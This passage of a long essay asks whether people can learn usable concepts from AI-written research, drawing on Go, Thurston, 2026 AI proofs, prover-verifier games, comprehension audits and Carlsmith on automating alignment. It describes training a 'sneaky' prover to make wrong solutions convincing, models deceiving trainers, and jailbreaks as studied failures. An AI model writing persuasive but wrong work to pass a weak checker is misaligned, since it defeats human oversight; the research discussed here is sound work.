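The quality of play had barely changed in 66 years, and then it rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and found that this move tended to come earlier after 2016. Before then, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

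A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as better training in general. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes a natural experiment. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

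But players could have improved by memorising the program's moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the machine's solutions and pass them on. Shin and colleagues tested whether copying could explain the whole improvement. They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched the program's first choice and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99% of games have reached a position new to the players. It also rose on moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would have been no use.

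These results make it unlikely that players only memorized sequences, but they could still have copied the program in a looser way. A professional could learn from the program that an early invasion of the corner is usually good, apply that rule in positions she has never seen, and pass all three of these tests without knowing why the rule works. Still, such a rule is worth much more than a slogan, because it improves her play in unfamiliar positions against opponents who are trying to exploit its weaknesses, and she loses games if she applies it where it fails.

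Players probably did both, and the data don't show how much of each. The programs they learned from recommend moves and estimate the chance of winning but don't give reasons, so the players had to find the reasons themselves, if they found any.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

A Go player can benefit from a move she doesn't understand, but a mathematical answer that nobody understands may leave out most of what people wanted. William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, not by meeting a quota of theorems.

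Thurston's example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof was controversial because it relied on a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, as well as know that it was, and had little to do with doubts about its truth. He compared this with beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

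Thurston had a more painful example from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in the usual formidable style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, though he insists that plenty of interesting questions were left. He blames his papers, which didn't explain background that few readers had, and the reduced credit available to anyone who came after him. By the time he wrote the essay, he thought few mathematicians understood the subject as well as people had when he was working on it.

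When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated instead on teaching people his ways of thinking. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200, and held back some results so that others could prove them. Teaching this way was slow. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and for other parts the reverse was true. But the field flourished, and he concluded that mathematicians had wanted to learn how he thought more than they wanted his proof.

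Thurston had a personal stake here. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for announcing a grand result without fully publishing the proof. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that understanding comes on many levels, and that someone of his extraordinary ability should be careful about generalising from what he needed. That is a fair warning about informal proofs, but it does less to weaken the story about foliations, because Thurston's theorems there were correct and he says that the way he presented them did the damage.

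### The unit-distance proof

In 2026 mathematicians began to receive important proofs from AI systems, and the first famous one went well. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Arranging the points in a suitable grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the maximum is at most n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number.

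*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the views of several leading mathematicians. Noga Alon, who had often heard Erdős lecture on the problem, calls the solution an outstanding achievement and says the AI did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do. According to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a group of mathematicians simplified the AI's argument and checked it themselves. Another team checked the argument by computer in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by explicit rules. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that this took 14,831 lines and assumed only two earlier results, which the team compared with their published sources by hand.

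People also quickly used the result, as the reference list of *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) shows. OpenAI announced the disproof on May 20. The next day somebody asked on MathOverflow, a question site for research mathematicians, how large the exponent could be, and an answer appeared two days later. Will Sawin, who commented on the disproof, wrote a paper with an explicit value for the bound, and by June others were trying to improve on it. OpenAI also says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the work has inspired further developments, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

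This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that people learned ideas from an AI's text. Working out an explicit exponent from an argument that only shows one exists requires drawing a consequence from the argument, which is hard to do with only a feeling of clarity. It isn't a controlled test, since people could also use AI for the follow-up work. Most mathematicians also probably didn't read the model's own text. As with Faraday and Maxwell, a few skilled readers did the hard work and then wrote something that others could learn from.

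### Understanding after the proof

In September OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, which Terence Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Like Thurston, they argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which they said takes time and human interaction (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026).

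Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects that a "village" of mathematicians may have to interpret an AI's proof together, and doesn't think this is necessarily bad.

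Others think that understanding will come later. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the Navier–Stokes proof, attributes this view to Tim Gowers, a medallist who didn't sign, and to Scott Armstrong. On this view, mathematicians will need some weeks to understand the proof, and the only change is that understanding used to come before the proof. The essay also quotes M. Levent Doğan, who asks why an AI that becomes extremely good at proving theorems should stay unable to explain them. The essay replies that mathematicians should wait for the explanation before they accept the proof.

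The unit-distance proof supports the optimists, since mathematicians understood it within weeks. But Thurston's theorems about foliations were also available to study, and hardly anyone came to understand them. Whether people come to understand new proofs depends on how many there are and how much help readers get.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and most took an average of three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. Only ten of the groups come with summaries of the model's reasoning.

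Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a computer-checked proof in Lean. A day after the release, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error, which reduced the total from 722 to 719. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted have not endorsed the findings.

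The physics paper *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) points out that even with a complete Lean proof, the machine-written formalisation may not match the original claim, and checking it doesn't tell anyone why the result is true. The paper suggests examining such proofs by taking out manageable pieces and deriving them again by familiar methods, perhaps with an AI's help.

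So far there is very little evidence that specialists can follow the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who learned that one of his favourite problems had been solved. He tried to read the paper but found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is only one reader's experience of one paper. Experts' praise for the results isn't evidence that they understood them either. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich, a professor at Rutgers, as saying that a person with the new result on the Riemann hypothesis would win an instant Fields Medal, but he could judge the claim's importance without having followed the proof.

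Some measurements may explain the difficulty. Mathematicians shorten proofs by proving a lemma once and citing it whenever they need it. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much of the possible shortening formal proofs achieved by comparing them with versions that spell everything out at each use. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of it, against 73% in mathlib, the standard library of Lean proofs. Among proofs that didn't call on automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) similarly finds that AI systems rebuild results from the foundations where a person would cite a known theorem. It suggests that readers who expect this will find the proofs less strange, and that training could change this habit.

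Known theorems help experts keep track of where they are in an argument, so a proof without them would be hard to follow even if every line were clear. This explanation is plausible, but neither measurement was a test of whether people understood the proofs.

The number of manuscripts is a separate problem. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), written by people who have AI-generated solutions of their own to release, says they can't digest them all. They propose that groups of mathematicians volunteer to work through particular results, identify which ideas are new, and publish readable versions for others to build on. They fear that poorly understood papers will otherwise pile up. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding the major results.

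*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) asks what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read. Mathematicians could still cite such a result, as people cited Thurston's theorem on three-dimensional spaces before they had worked through the proof, but then somebody understood it and could answer questions. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that a written proof used to be evidence that its author understood the subject, and that AI-generated text is no longer evidence that the person submitting it does.

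It is too early to know whether mathematicians will reuse ideas from the October release. Someone found a sign error within a day, which shows that they read closely or had a machine do so, but they could have noticed a missing minus sign without understanding the idea behind the proof.

### What conceptual alignment research would have to do without

In the successful cases, the readers were experts. The grandmasters and the mathematicians who took up the unit-distance proof already knew nearly everything except the new idea, and Boyd thinks telling works in that situation. Alignment has experts too, but they come from philosophy, mathematics and machine learning, so an AI's analysis might need several versions, much as Thurston gave topologists and analysts different explanations.

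In chess and in the unit-distance case, someone had also prepared the material. Schut and colleagues discarded more than 97% of the concepts they extracted, and mathematicians rewrote the model's proof before most people used it. Go players had no such help, but they had thousands of games to learn from. Readers mostly received the October manuscripts without this preparation. Alignment researchers could distil an AI's analysis for one another, as Olah and Carter recommend, if they were willing to take the time.

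Schut and colleagues could tell which concepts were teachable by counting how often the student network found the right move. Researchers would have much more trouble finding a standard of correctness for an AI's new concept of agency. They could give the concept to a second model and test whether it then classified unfamiliar systems better, but they would have to decide what "better" meant for a river or a thermostat with a broken sensor, and they wanted the concept because they disagreed about such cases. They could measure whether the second model had learned to agree with the first, but both models might share the same confused idea.

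Conceptual analysis also lacks the feedback that Go and mathematics provide. A Go player who has misunderstood the program's idea finds out over the next few games, and a mathematician who misreads a proof will usually get stuck when she tries to extend it. Someone who adopts a bad definition of "optimiser" doesn't find out until someone thinks of a counterexample like the liver.

This also affects what reuse can prove. Sawin turned the AI's argument into an explicit exponent that other mathematicians could check, so his paper was evidence that he had understood the argument. If a researcher builds a theory of dangerous optimisers on an AI's definition, and ten colleagues build on her theory, that shows only that the definition is easy to use, which is also true of the conspiracy theories Nguyen describes and isn't evidence of understanding.

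## How can understanding be tested and improved?

A researcher can therefore feel that she understands an AI's definition of an optimiser, and even build a theory on it, without understanding it. She would find this out from a test taken without help, and she can give herself a rough one in about an hour.

### What a reader can do alone

Before she reads the analysis, she should write down her own answer to the question it addresses. The tutoring trials suggest that trying first helps people learn, though they didn't isolate its effect. In conceptual work, the first attempt is also a useful record, because the right answer tends to sound obvious afterwards and she may not notice that the text has changed her mind. Suppose she wrote that an optimiser is "something that tries to get what it wants", and the analysis defines it by the difference it makes to the world. She can then see that the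 two definitions conflict, and has to decide which is wrong.

She can also explain the text to herself as she reads, which psychologists call self-explanation. Early research found only a correlation. According to Bielaczyc, Pirolli and Brown (1995), students who used particular strategies for explaining material to themselves did better on related problems, but that could be because good students do more of it. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) tested whether the explaining itself helps by asking 14 eighth-graders to explain a text to themselves, without extensive training. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the experiment, they did this after every sentence, while the comparison group read the text twice so that both groups spent the same time on it. The pupils who explained did better on questions about remembering the text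 and applying it. The prompts were simple, and Seneca Learning's *Self-Explaining 2* lists some of them, such as what new information a line provides, how it relates to what you've already read, and whether it raises a question.

Later experiments have found similar benefits across many subjects and ages, though the technique works better under some conditions than others. The comparison with rereading is useful because many people reread a difficult analysis. But Chi and colleagues gave their pupils a text about settled facts. Someone who asks why each sentence of a flawed analysis is true may well think of reasons for the false ones too.

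So the reader also needs to close the text and try cases it didn't cover. Suppose the text gave the definition Filan criticised, that a thing optimises for a result if there is much more of that result with the thing than without it. She could test whether this definition makes a river that keeps reaching the sea an optimiser. It does, because far less water would get there without the river. But this case works the same way as the bottle cap example, so anyone who has read about the cap can answer quickly.

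A thermostat with a broken sensor makes a better question. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees, but the sensor is stuck at 10, so the heating never switches off and the house reaches 30. Without the thermostat, the house would be at 10. By the definition, the thermostat is optimising for a hot house and not for 20 degrees, since the house is as far from 20 as it would be without it. Unlike the cap and the liver, this example shows that the definition can't distinguish what a system is for from what it does when it breaks. A reader might call this a flaw, or reply that nobody watching from outside could distinguish them either, but she has to use the definition, not just repeat it, to give either answer.

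She can ask a colleague or a model for cases like this, provided she asks only for the questions and answers them herself.

### Builder and Breaker

It is hard to search thoroughly for counterexamples to an idea you like, so a procedure helps. The alignment researcher Abram Demski describes one in a 2022 LessWrong post, *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He took it from a report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, which presents its reasoning as a conversation between two imaginary characters. Builder makes a proposal and argues for it. Breaker looks for an assumption in the argument and describes a plausible situation in which that assumption would be false. Builder can then repair the proposal, argue that the situation isn't plausible, or run an experiment if one could settle the matter.

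Demski thinks of this as a cooperative game in which both players want to know which ideas work. Breaker is mainly responsible for not accepting bad ideas, and Builder for not giving up on good ones. Demski regards this as more or less the ordinary method of philosophy, written down.

One critic said that, in his experience, people who work this way treat every speculative danger as a refutation and contort their proposals to avoid it until they lose touch with the real problem. Demski answered that this would be a fault in how people use the method, since Builder can argue back and return to ideas that had looked unpromising. The critic largely accepted this and said he had been describing the practice as he remembered it. A reader therefore has to play Builder as seriously as Breaker. The thermostat may be a reason to repair the definition or limit what she uses it for, rather than discard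 it.

The method also helps with reading. Demski says he could forgive someone for concluding from the alignment literature that researchers are confident AI systems will "wirehead", or seize control of their own reward signal. He thinks the arguments show only that reward signals can't rule this out. A reader who mistakes Breaker's statements for predictions has misunderstood the analysis, even if she can recite it.

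If a model plays Breaker, the reader has to make the repairs herself and finds out whether she can. If it plays both Builder and Breaker, she only reads arguments for and against the idea, which may help her judge it but doesn't make her use it. Demski proposes the method as a way to organise research and doesn't measure what people learn from it.

### Training models to write text that others can check

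The reader's work also depends on how the analysis is written, and researchers have tried to train models to write more clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first showed that the usual incentive, rewarding a model only for correct answers, can make its writing less clear. A model trained this way on school mathematics problems got better at them, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

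Their alternative was a game in which a large model, the prover, writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. Half the time, the researchers instruct the prover to be helpful and reward it more for correct solutions that convince the verifier. The other half, they instruct it to be "sneaky" and reward it more for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. After each round, they retrain the verifier on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, so tricks that worked before stop working. Over time, the helpful prover has to write solutions that even a weak reader can confirm are correct.

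The training helped people as well as the verifier. As it continued, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. They got worse at judging the sneaky ones, although that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but a verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

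Training the model to be clear made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. On a similar set of problems with small, older models, the translator's answers were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the older method got 22.3% right. They acknowledge that the older method may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test the translations on people.

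Separating discovery from explanation makes sense in conceptual research, and Maxwell did roughly this kind of explaining for Faraday. But both training methods need an answer key, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are right. Kim and Lee's method also uses the key to discourage the translator from making a wrong solution convincing. Without a key for definitions of agency, a translator might learn to make any definition convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many subjects with known answers might also write clearly about other subjects, but they didn't test this.

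The people in the OpenAI study also only had to say whether a solution was correct, not solve a similar problem afterwards.

### Scoring a text by what its reader can predict

Some newer measures come closer to testing whether a reader can use what she has read, though the readers are models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives weaker models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning and measures how often they get the right answer. On 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, leading open models scored relatively poorly on this measure. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a related test, in which a model must predict the answer from an unfinished solution without seeing the original problem.

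Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, propose something similar for whole bodies of research. They expect AI systems to produce more alignment research than people can read. They suggest having an AI periodically write a "compactification", a small number of new papers that capture what the larger collection found. A separate AI would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original ones. More accurate predictions would give the compactification a higher score, and developers could train models to raise that score. People would then have much less to read and check.

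This is distillation with a measurable target, which Olah and Carter never had. It also resembles a test with new-case questions, as long as the short papers don't just list the conclusions. A compactification that states a principle from which the reader can work out fifty results is worth more than a table of fifty results. The scoring would have to favour the principle, for example by limiting length or by asking about conclusions the writer didn't know would be tested.

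But the score wouldn't show whether the conclusions are true. If the original papers all rely on a confused idea of what an optimiser is, a summary that passes on the confusion will score well. A second AI may also need less explanation than a person, especially if it had the same training as the writer and already shares its concepts. Testing a few summaries on human readers would show how closely their scores match the AI's. Bowkis and colleagues list the proposal among ideas for future research and haven't tried it.

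### Comprehension audits

An organisation can also make people demonstrate their understanding to someone else. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose this for companies that use AI to develop AI. They worry that the sheer volume of work will lead people to approve things they don't understand. They found that reviewers of public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, now write about half as many comments per line of code as they did in early 2024.

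Their audits examine people rather than software. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, follow its research and choose a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change in how a model is trained. They may choose it because it is important, because there are signs that nobody looked at it closely, or at random. Random choice makes it possible to work out how many audits are enough. If a fraction $f$ of contributions would fail, the chance that $n$ audits find at least one failure is

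$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If a quarter would fail, 17 audits are 99% likely to find one. If a tenth would fail, 22 audits are 90% likely to.

The auditors study the contribution first, without telling the people responsible for it. They then call a meeting at short notice, too soon for anyone to learn the work from scratch. The meeting is like the oral examination for a doctorate and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work. No single person has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one person must be able to answer. How much they have to know depends on the subject:

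| Required depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The internals of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour, where contributors needn't know more than the industry does |

A fictional example, which Bodkin and colleagues drafted with an AI's help, shows why the questions can't be fixed in advance. A team has built a system that runs many experiments and automatically passes on the model with the best score. The team leader describes the system well and can justify its design. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the system leaves it out. A colleague then looks at the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs,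 so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether that has ever happened. The team fails, even though every routine check on its work had looked fine.

The grades are a pass, a conditional pass and a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas and sets a deadline for closing them. After a failure, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that somebody understands it. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release, and the company has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal. If a meeting doesn't happen in time, the work is on hold until it does. Individuals don't face discipline or worse performance reviews, which should make them more willing to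 admit what they don't know.

### Auditing a disputed idea

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours for each contribution, and 150 hours of the company's time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. A large AI company could easily spare the time, but a small group of alignment theorists probably couldn't. Random sampling is better at detecting a general decline in understanding than at finding a particular mistake. If a lot of other work depends on one confused definition, the auditors should choose that definition deliberately.

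The short notice is meant to prevent cramming. This matters when a company has already acted on work that nobody understood, but it matters less for deconfusion. If a researcher studies an AI's analysis the night before and can then handle unfamiliar cases, she has understood it, and a second test a month later would show whether her understanding lasted. Rehearsed fluency is a greater danger, because an auditor who also finds a seductive theory clear may not think of the questions that would challenge it. Auditors may use AI to prepare, but if they learned the idea from the same model as the researcher, they may share her blind spots.

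Grading is harder still. In a second fictional example, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test on a different machine, and reports only the new result. When the auditors press him, he admits that he can't justify leaving out the first. He passes, with recommendations, because he knows what he did and can discuss its limits. Bodkin and colleagues want a clear signal of lost understanding, so they don't count errors of scientific judgment as failures of comprehension. By this standard, a team that chose a bad definition of "optimiser" could pass easily by explaining the definition and how it chose it.

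That rule is reasonable for software, where other checks can catch a bad judgment. In conceptual research, noticing that an idea has failed is a large part of understanding it, so auditors would have to test for this ability without simply rewarding people who agree with them. They can do this by asking what an idea implies. Supporters and opponents of the definition of optimisation that Filan criticises can agree that it counts his liver as optimising his bank balance, even if they disagree about whether that refutes it. Auditors could therefore grade a researcher on whether she sees the implication, recognises why it is awkward and knows the drawbacks of a fix, without grading her verdict on the definition. This would still miss any problem the auditors hadn't thought of.

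The lowest tier would need to change too. It doesn't require contributors to know more about the causes of AI behaviour than the industry does, which is fair when nobody knows more. But a team that relies on an AI's new theory of those causes should have to explain the theory, because it is part of the team's work.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described so far tested alignment researchers on alignment concepts. Such an experiment wouldn't be very difficult to run. Researchers would read an analysis by an AI or a human expert, on topics matched for difficulty, without being told which they had. They would rate their own understanding and predict their score on a test. A week or so later, they would answer questions about new cases under supervision, without the text or any AI. Supervision matters because warnings alone didn't stop people from using AI in Shen and Tamkin's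 pilots.

The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the experiment should be able to detect. Half a standard deviation is a reasonable target, a little more than the difference between chatbots and note-taking in the English schools. Suppose the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. With separate groups, each needs about

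$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 63$$

people, or 64 with a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data. If everyone reads one analysis of each kind, on different topics, about 34 people are enough in total. That assumes the difference is half a standard deviation of the paired differences, meaning each person's score on one topic minus their score on the other. These differences vary as much as the scores themselves only if the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5. If it were 0.3, detecting half a standard deviation of the scores would take about 46 people.

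But two topics wouldn't be enough, no matter how many people took part. One AI analysis might happen to be excellent, or one expert's badly written, so the experiment should use several topics and several texts on each. It also needs some people who take the test without reading either analysis. Otherwise, equal scores could mean that both texts worked or that neither did.

Writing the questions would be the hardest part. People who know the topics but haven't seen the texts should write them, so that the questions don't favour either text. At least one question per topic should involve a case where the idea fails, without revealing that it fails. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying problems that specialists can judge easily and other people can't, which would help here. For example, a topic that philosophers of action have mostly settled might still be new to a machine-learning researcher.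 For more disputed topics, markers could grade implications rather than verdicts, as auditors could. Two markers should grade each answer without knowing what its writer had read. If they often disagree about the right answer to a question, it measures agreement with the marker and shouldn't count.

The most worrying result would be if the AI's readers expected to do as well as the expert's readers but did worse, because they would have gained the feeling of understanding but less of the ability. If neither group did better than people who had read nothing, the problem would be with learning concepts by reading, and a better human writer might not solve it either.

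## Why might conceptual research be harder to delegate than empirical research?

If readers gained nothing usable from an AI's analysis, that would be a much bigger problem for conceptual alignment research than for empirical research. A company that uses AI to find training methods that make a model lie less often could continue, because it can count the lies before and after training. But if the company used AI to work out what should count as a lie, it couldn't easily tell whether the answer was good, and even a good answer would be useless if nobody there could apply it.

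### Three kinds of domain

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how hard it is to tell good work from bad. Developers who can tell the difference can train an AI to do better work, or at least keep adjusting it until it does. Carlsmith therefore sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them.

In some fields, researchers can measure progress with a number. For example, when developers train a language model to predict text from the internet, they can calculate exactly how well it predicts. AI development has many such numbers, and some people think this makes AI development unusually easy. Alignment research has a few too, such as how often a model flatters its users.

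In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as biology or physics, people also ask vaguer questions, like whether an experiment was worth doing, what its results mean and what to try next. He says experts in these fields still tend to end up agreeing because they keep testing their ideas against experiments and can check one another's mathematics. Experts have more trouble agreeing in fields that lack these advantages, such as economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments. He counts most experimental work on alignment as normal science, and thinks it is in some ways easier than biology because researchers can examine any part of a model and run their tests at the speed of a computer.

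In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts about the distant future, people can only think and argue about a question. They don't see the answer, or at least not before they have to act. This definition depends on how people can check the research, not on how much hard thinking it takes. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions. A question can also stop being conceptual. People could once only argue about whether AI systems would deceive their trainers, but now they can test parts of the idea on real models.

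Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly poor record of evaluating conceptual research, such as research on the nature of agency, since they go on disagreeing about it for so long. Philosophers do often agree on which papers are good even when they disagree about the conclusions. This helps somewhat, because an AI that worked as well as the best human experts would be extremely useful even if it didn't settle every question. But he still finds the amount of disagreement worrying.

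### Starting with the experiments

Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating empirical alignment research than conceptual research, and he thinks automating empirical work first would help with the rest. Automated researchers could run many experiments on how to evaluate work that people can't easily judge.

One of his examples uses recent results in string theory that a model didn't see in training. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, would try to reproduce the results with the model's help. They might have two copies of the model argue for opposite answers, or break the problem into smaller parts. If they usually got the right results, this would be evidence that the procedure lets people supervise work they couldn't otherwise evaluate. Philosophy has fewer agreed answers, but experimenters could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find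 people who miss them, and see whether the same procedure helps those people notice the mistakes.

People can also judge work by where it came from. Someone who trusts the professors who wrote a string theory textbook doesn't have to check every equation. To trust an AI in this way, people would need evidence that it behaves as well on tasks they can't check as on tasks they can. Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on moderately difficult ones, and use the results to estimate its performance on problems too difficult for them to mark. They could also look inside the model for signs of whether it was trying to do good work.

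Companies have a strong financial reason to solve this problem, since they would also like AI systems to devise business strategies and cure diseases. Carlsmith takes some comfort from that, but warns that companies might solve it too late to help with alignment. Mistakes can also do more harm in alignment. If a training run fails, the company can try again, but it might not get a second chance after relying on a flawed argument that a powerful system is safe.

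These experiments would show whether people can reliably tell good work from bad, but not whether they have learned anything they could use. The physicists might correctly endorse a result in string theory without being able to derive anything from it. Similarly, a company could have very good reasons to accept an AI's definition of agency and still have nobody who could apply it to a new system.

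### What has to reach a person

Conceptual research also depends more on people understanding its results, and this would be true even if people could check both kinds of research equally well. A training change that reduces how often a model lies will do so whether or not anyone understands why. A clearer concept of an optimiser helps only by informing people's decisions about which systems to study, which arguments to accept and what to release, so it has no effect unless the people making those decisions can use it. Soares made a similar point when he attributed the value of logical induction to what people at MIRI had become able to do, rather than to the paper.

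The difference might be smaller for concepts that can be turned into software. If a definition of "optimiser" were precise enough, a programmer could write a tool that checks whether a network is an optimiser, and people could run the tool without understanding the definition. They would still have to judge whether it detects what they were worried about. AI systems might also make the decisions themselves. Carlsmith agrees that building a superintelligence safely probably requires deep understanding, but he doesn't think humans need to have it.

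### Two tasks, step by step

Suppose a manager at an AI company delegates an empirical task and a conceptual one. She asks one AI agent to reduce a model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. She asks another to work out which networks count as optimisers, so the company can study them more carefully before releasing them.

She can say exactly what she wants from the first task. The model currently agrees with a user's mistaken opinion on, say, 40% of test questions, and she wants to lower that number without making the model less capable. For the second task, she can describe Filan's worry about networks that turn out to be optimisers with slightly wrong aims, but she can't say precisely what a correct answer would look like; if she could, she wouldn't need to delegate the task.

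Both agents then try fifty ideas. The first trains a model with each method and drops the methods that don't work. The second looks for counterexamples to each definition and drops the definitions that seem to fail, so its choice is only as good as its own judgement of the cases.

When the results arrive, she tests the new model on questions the agent never saw, and it gives in only 10% of the time. The other agent has concluded that an optimiser is a system that searches for outputs that score well on some internal measure. She tries this definition on a chess program, the bottle cap and the liver, and it matches her judgment on all three, but these are the easy cases, which she already had an opinion about.

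Each agent also explains its work, and she misunderstands both explanations, though they seem perfectly clear to her. She thinks the training method taught the model to value the truth, when it actually taught the model to ignore sentences that begin "I think". If the model still gives in to opinions worded differently, a varied set of test questions will show this. If it doesn't give in on any of them, it really is less sycophantic, even though she is wrong about why. And if she predicts that valuing the truth will also make the model stop praising bad poems, she can test that in an afternoon.

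The definition's explanation used a chess program as its main example, so she thinks "searches" means listing several possible outputs and comparing them. She looks at a network that starts with one plan and improves it in small steps, as gradient ascent does. Since it never lists alternatives, she decides it isn't an optimiser, and the company releases it without further study. But the definition does cover this network, because improving a plan step by step is a kind of search.

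No test result reveals her mistake. If the network behaves well, she may never learn of it. If the network behaves badly six months later, people can blame the training data or the definition. A colleague might discover the misunderstanding sooner by classifying the same network independently, or by asking her whether gradient ascent is an optimiser. Otherwise the company gets little benefit from a good definition, because it needed her to understand it.

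### Ten measured failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) delegated ten tasks much like the first of these. The tasks covered failures such as sycophancy, deception, claims that a source doesn't support, and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into complying with a harmful request. For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it to train a small model for about half an hour, send the result to a separate evaluator, and post the score where the other agents could see it. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour.

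Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

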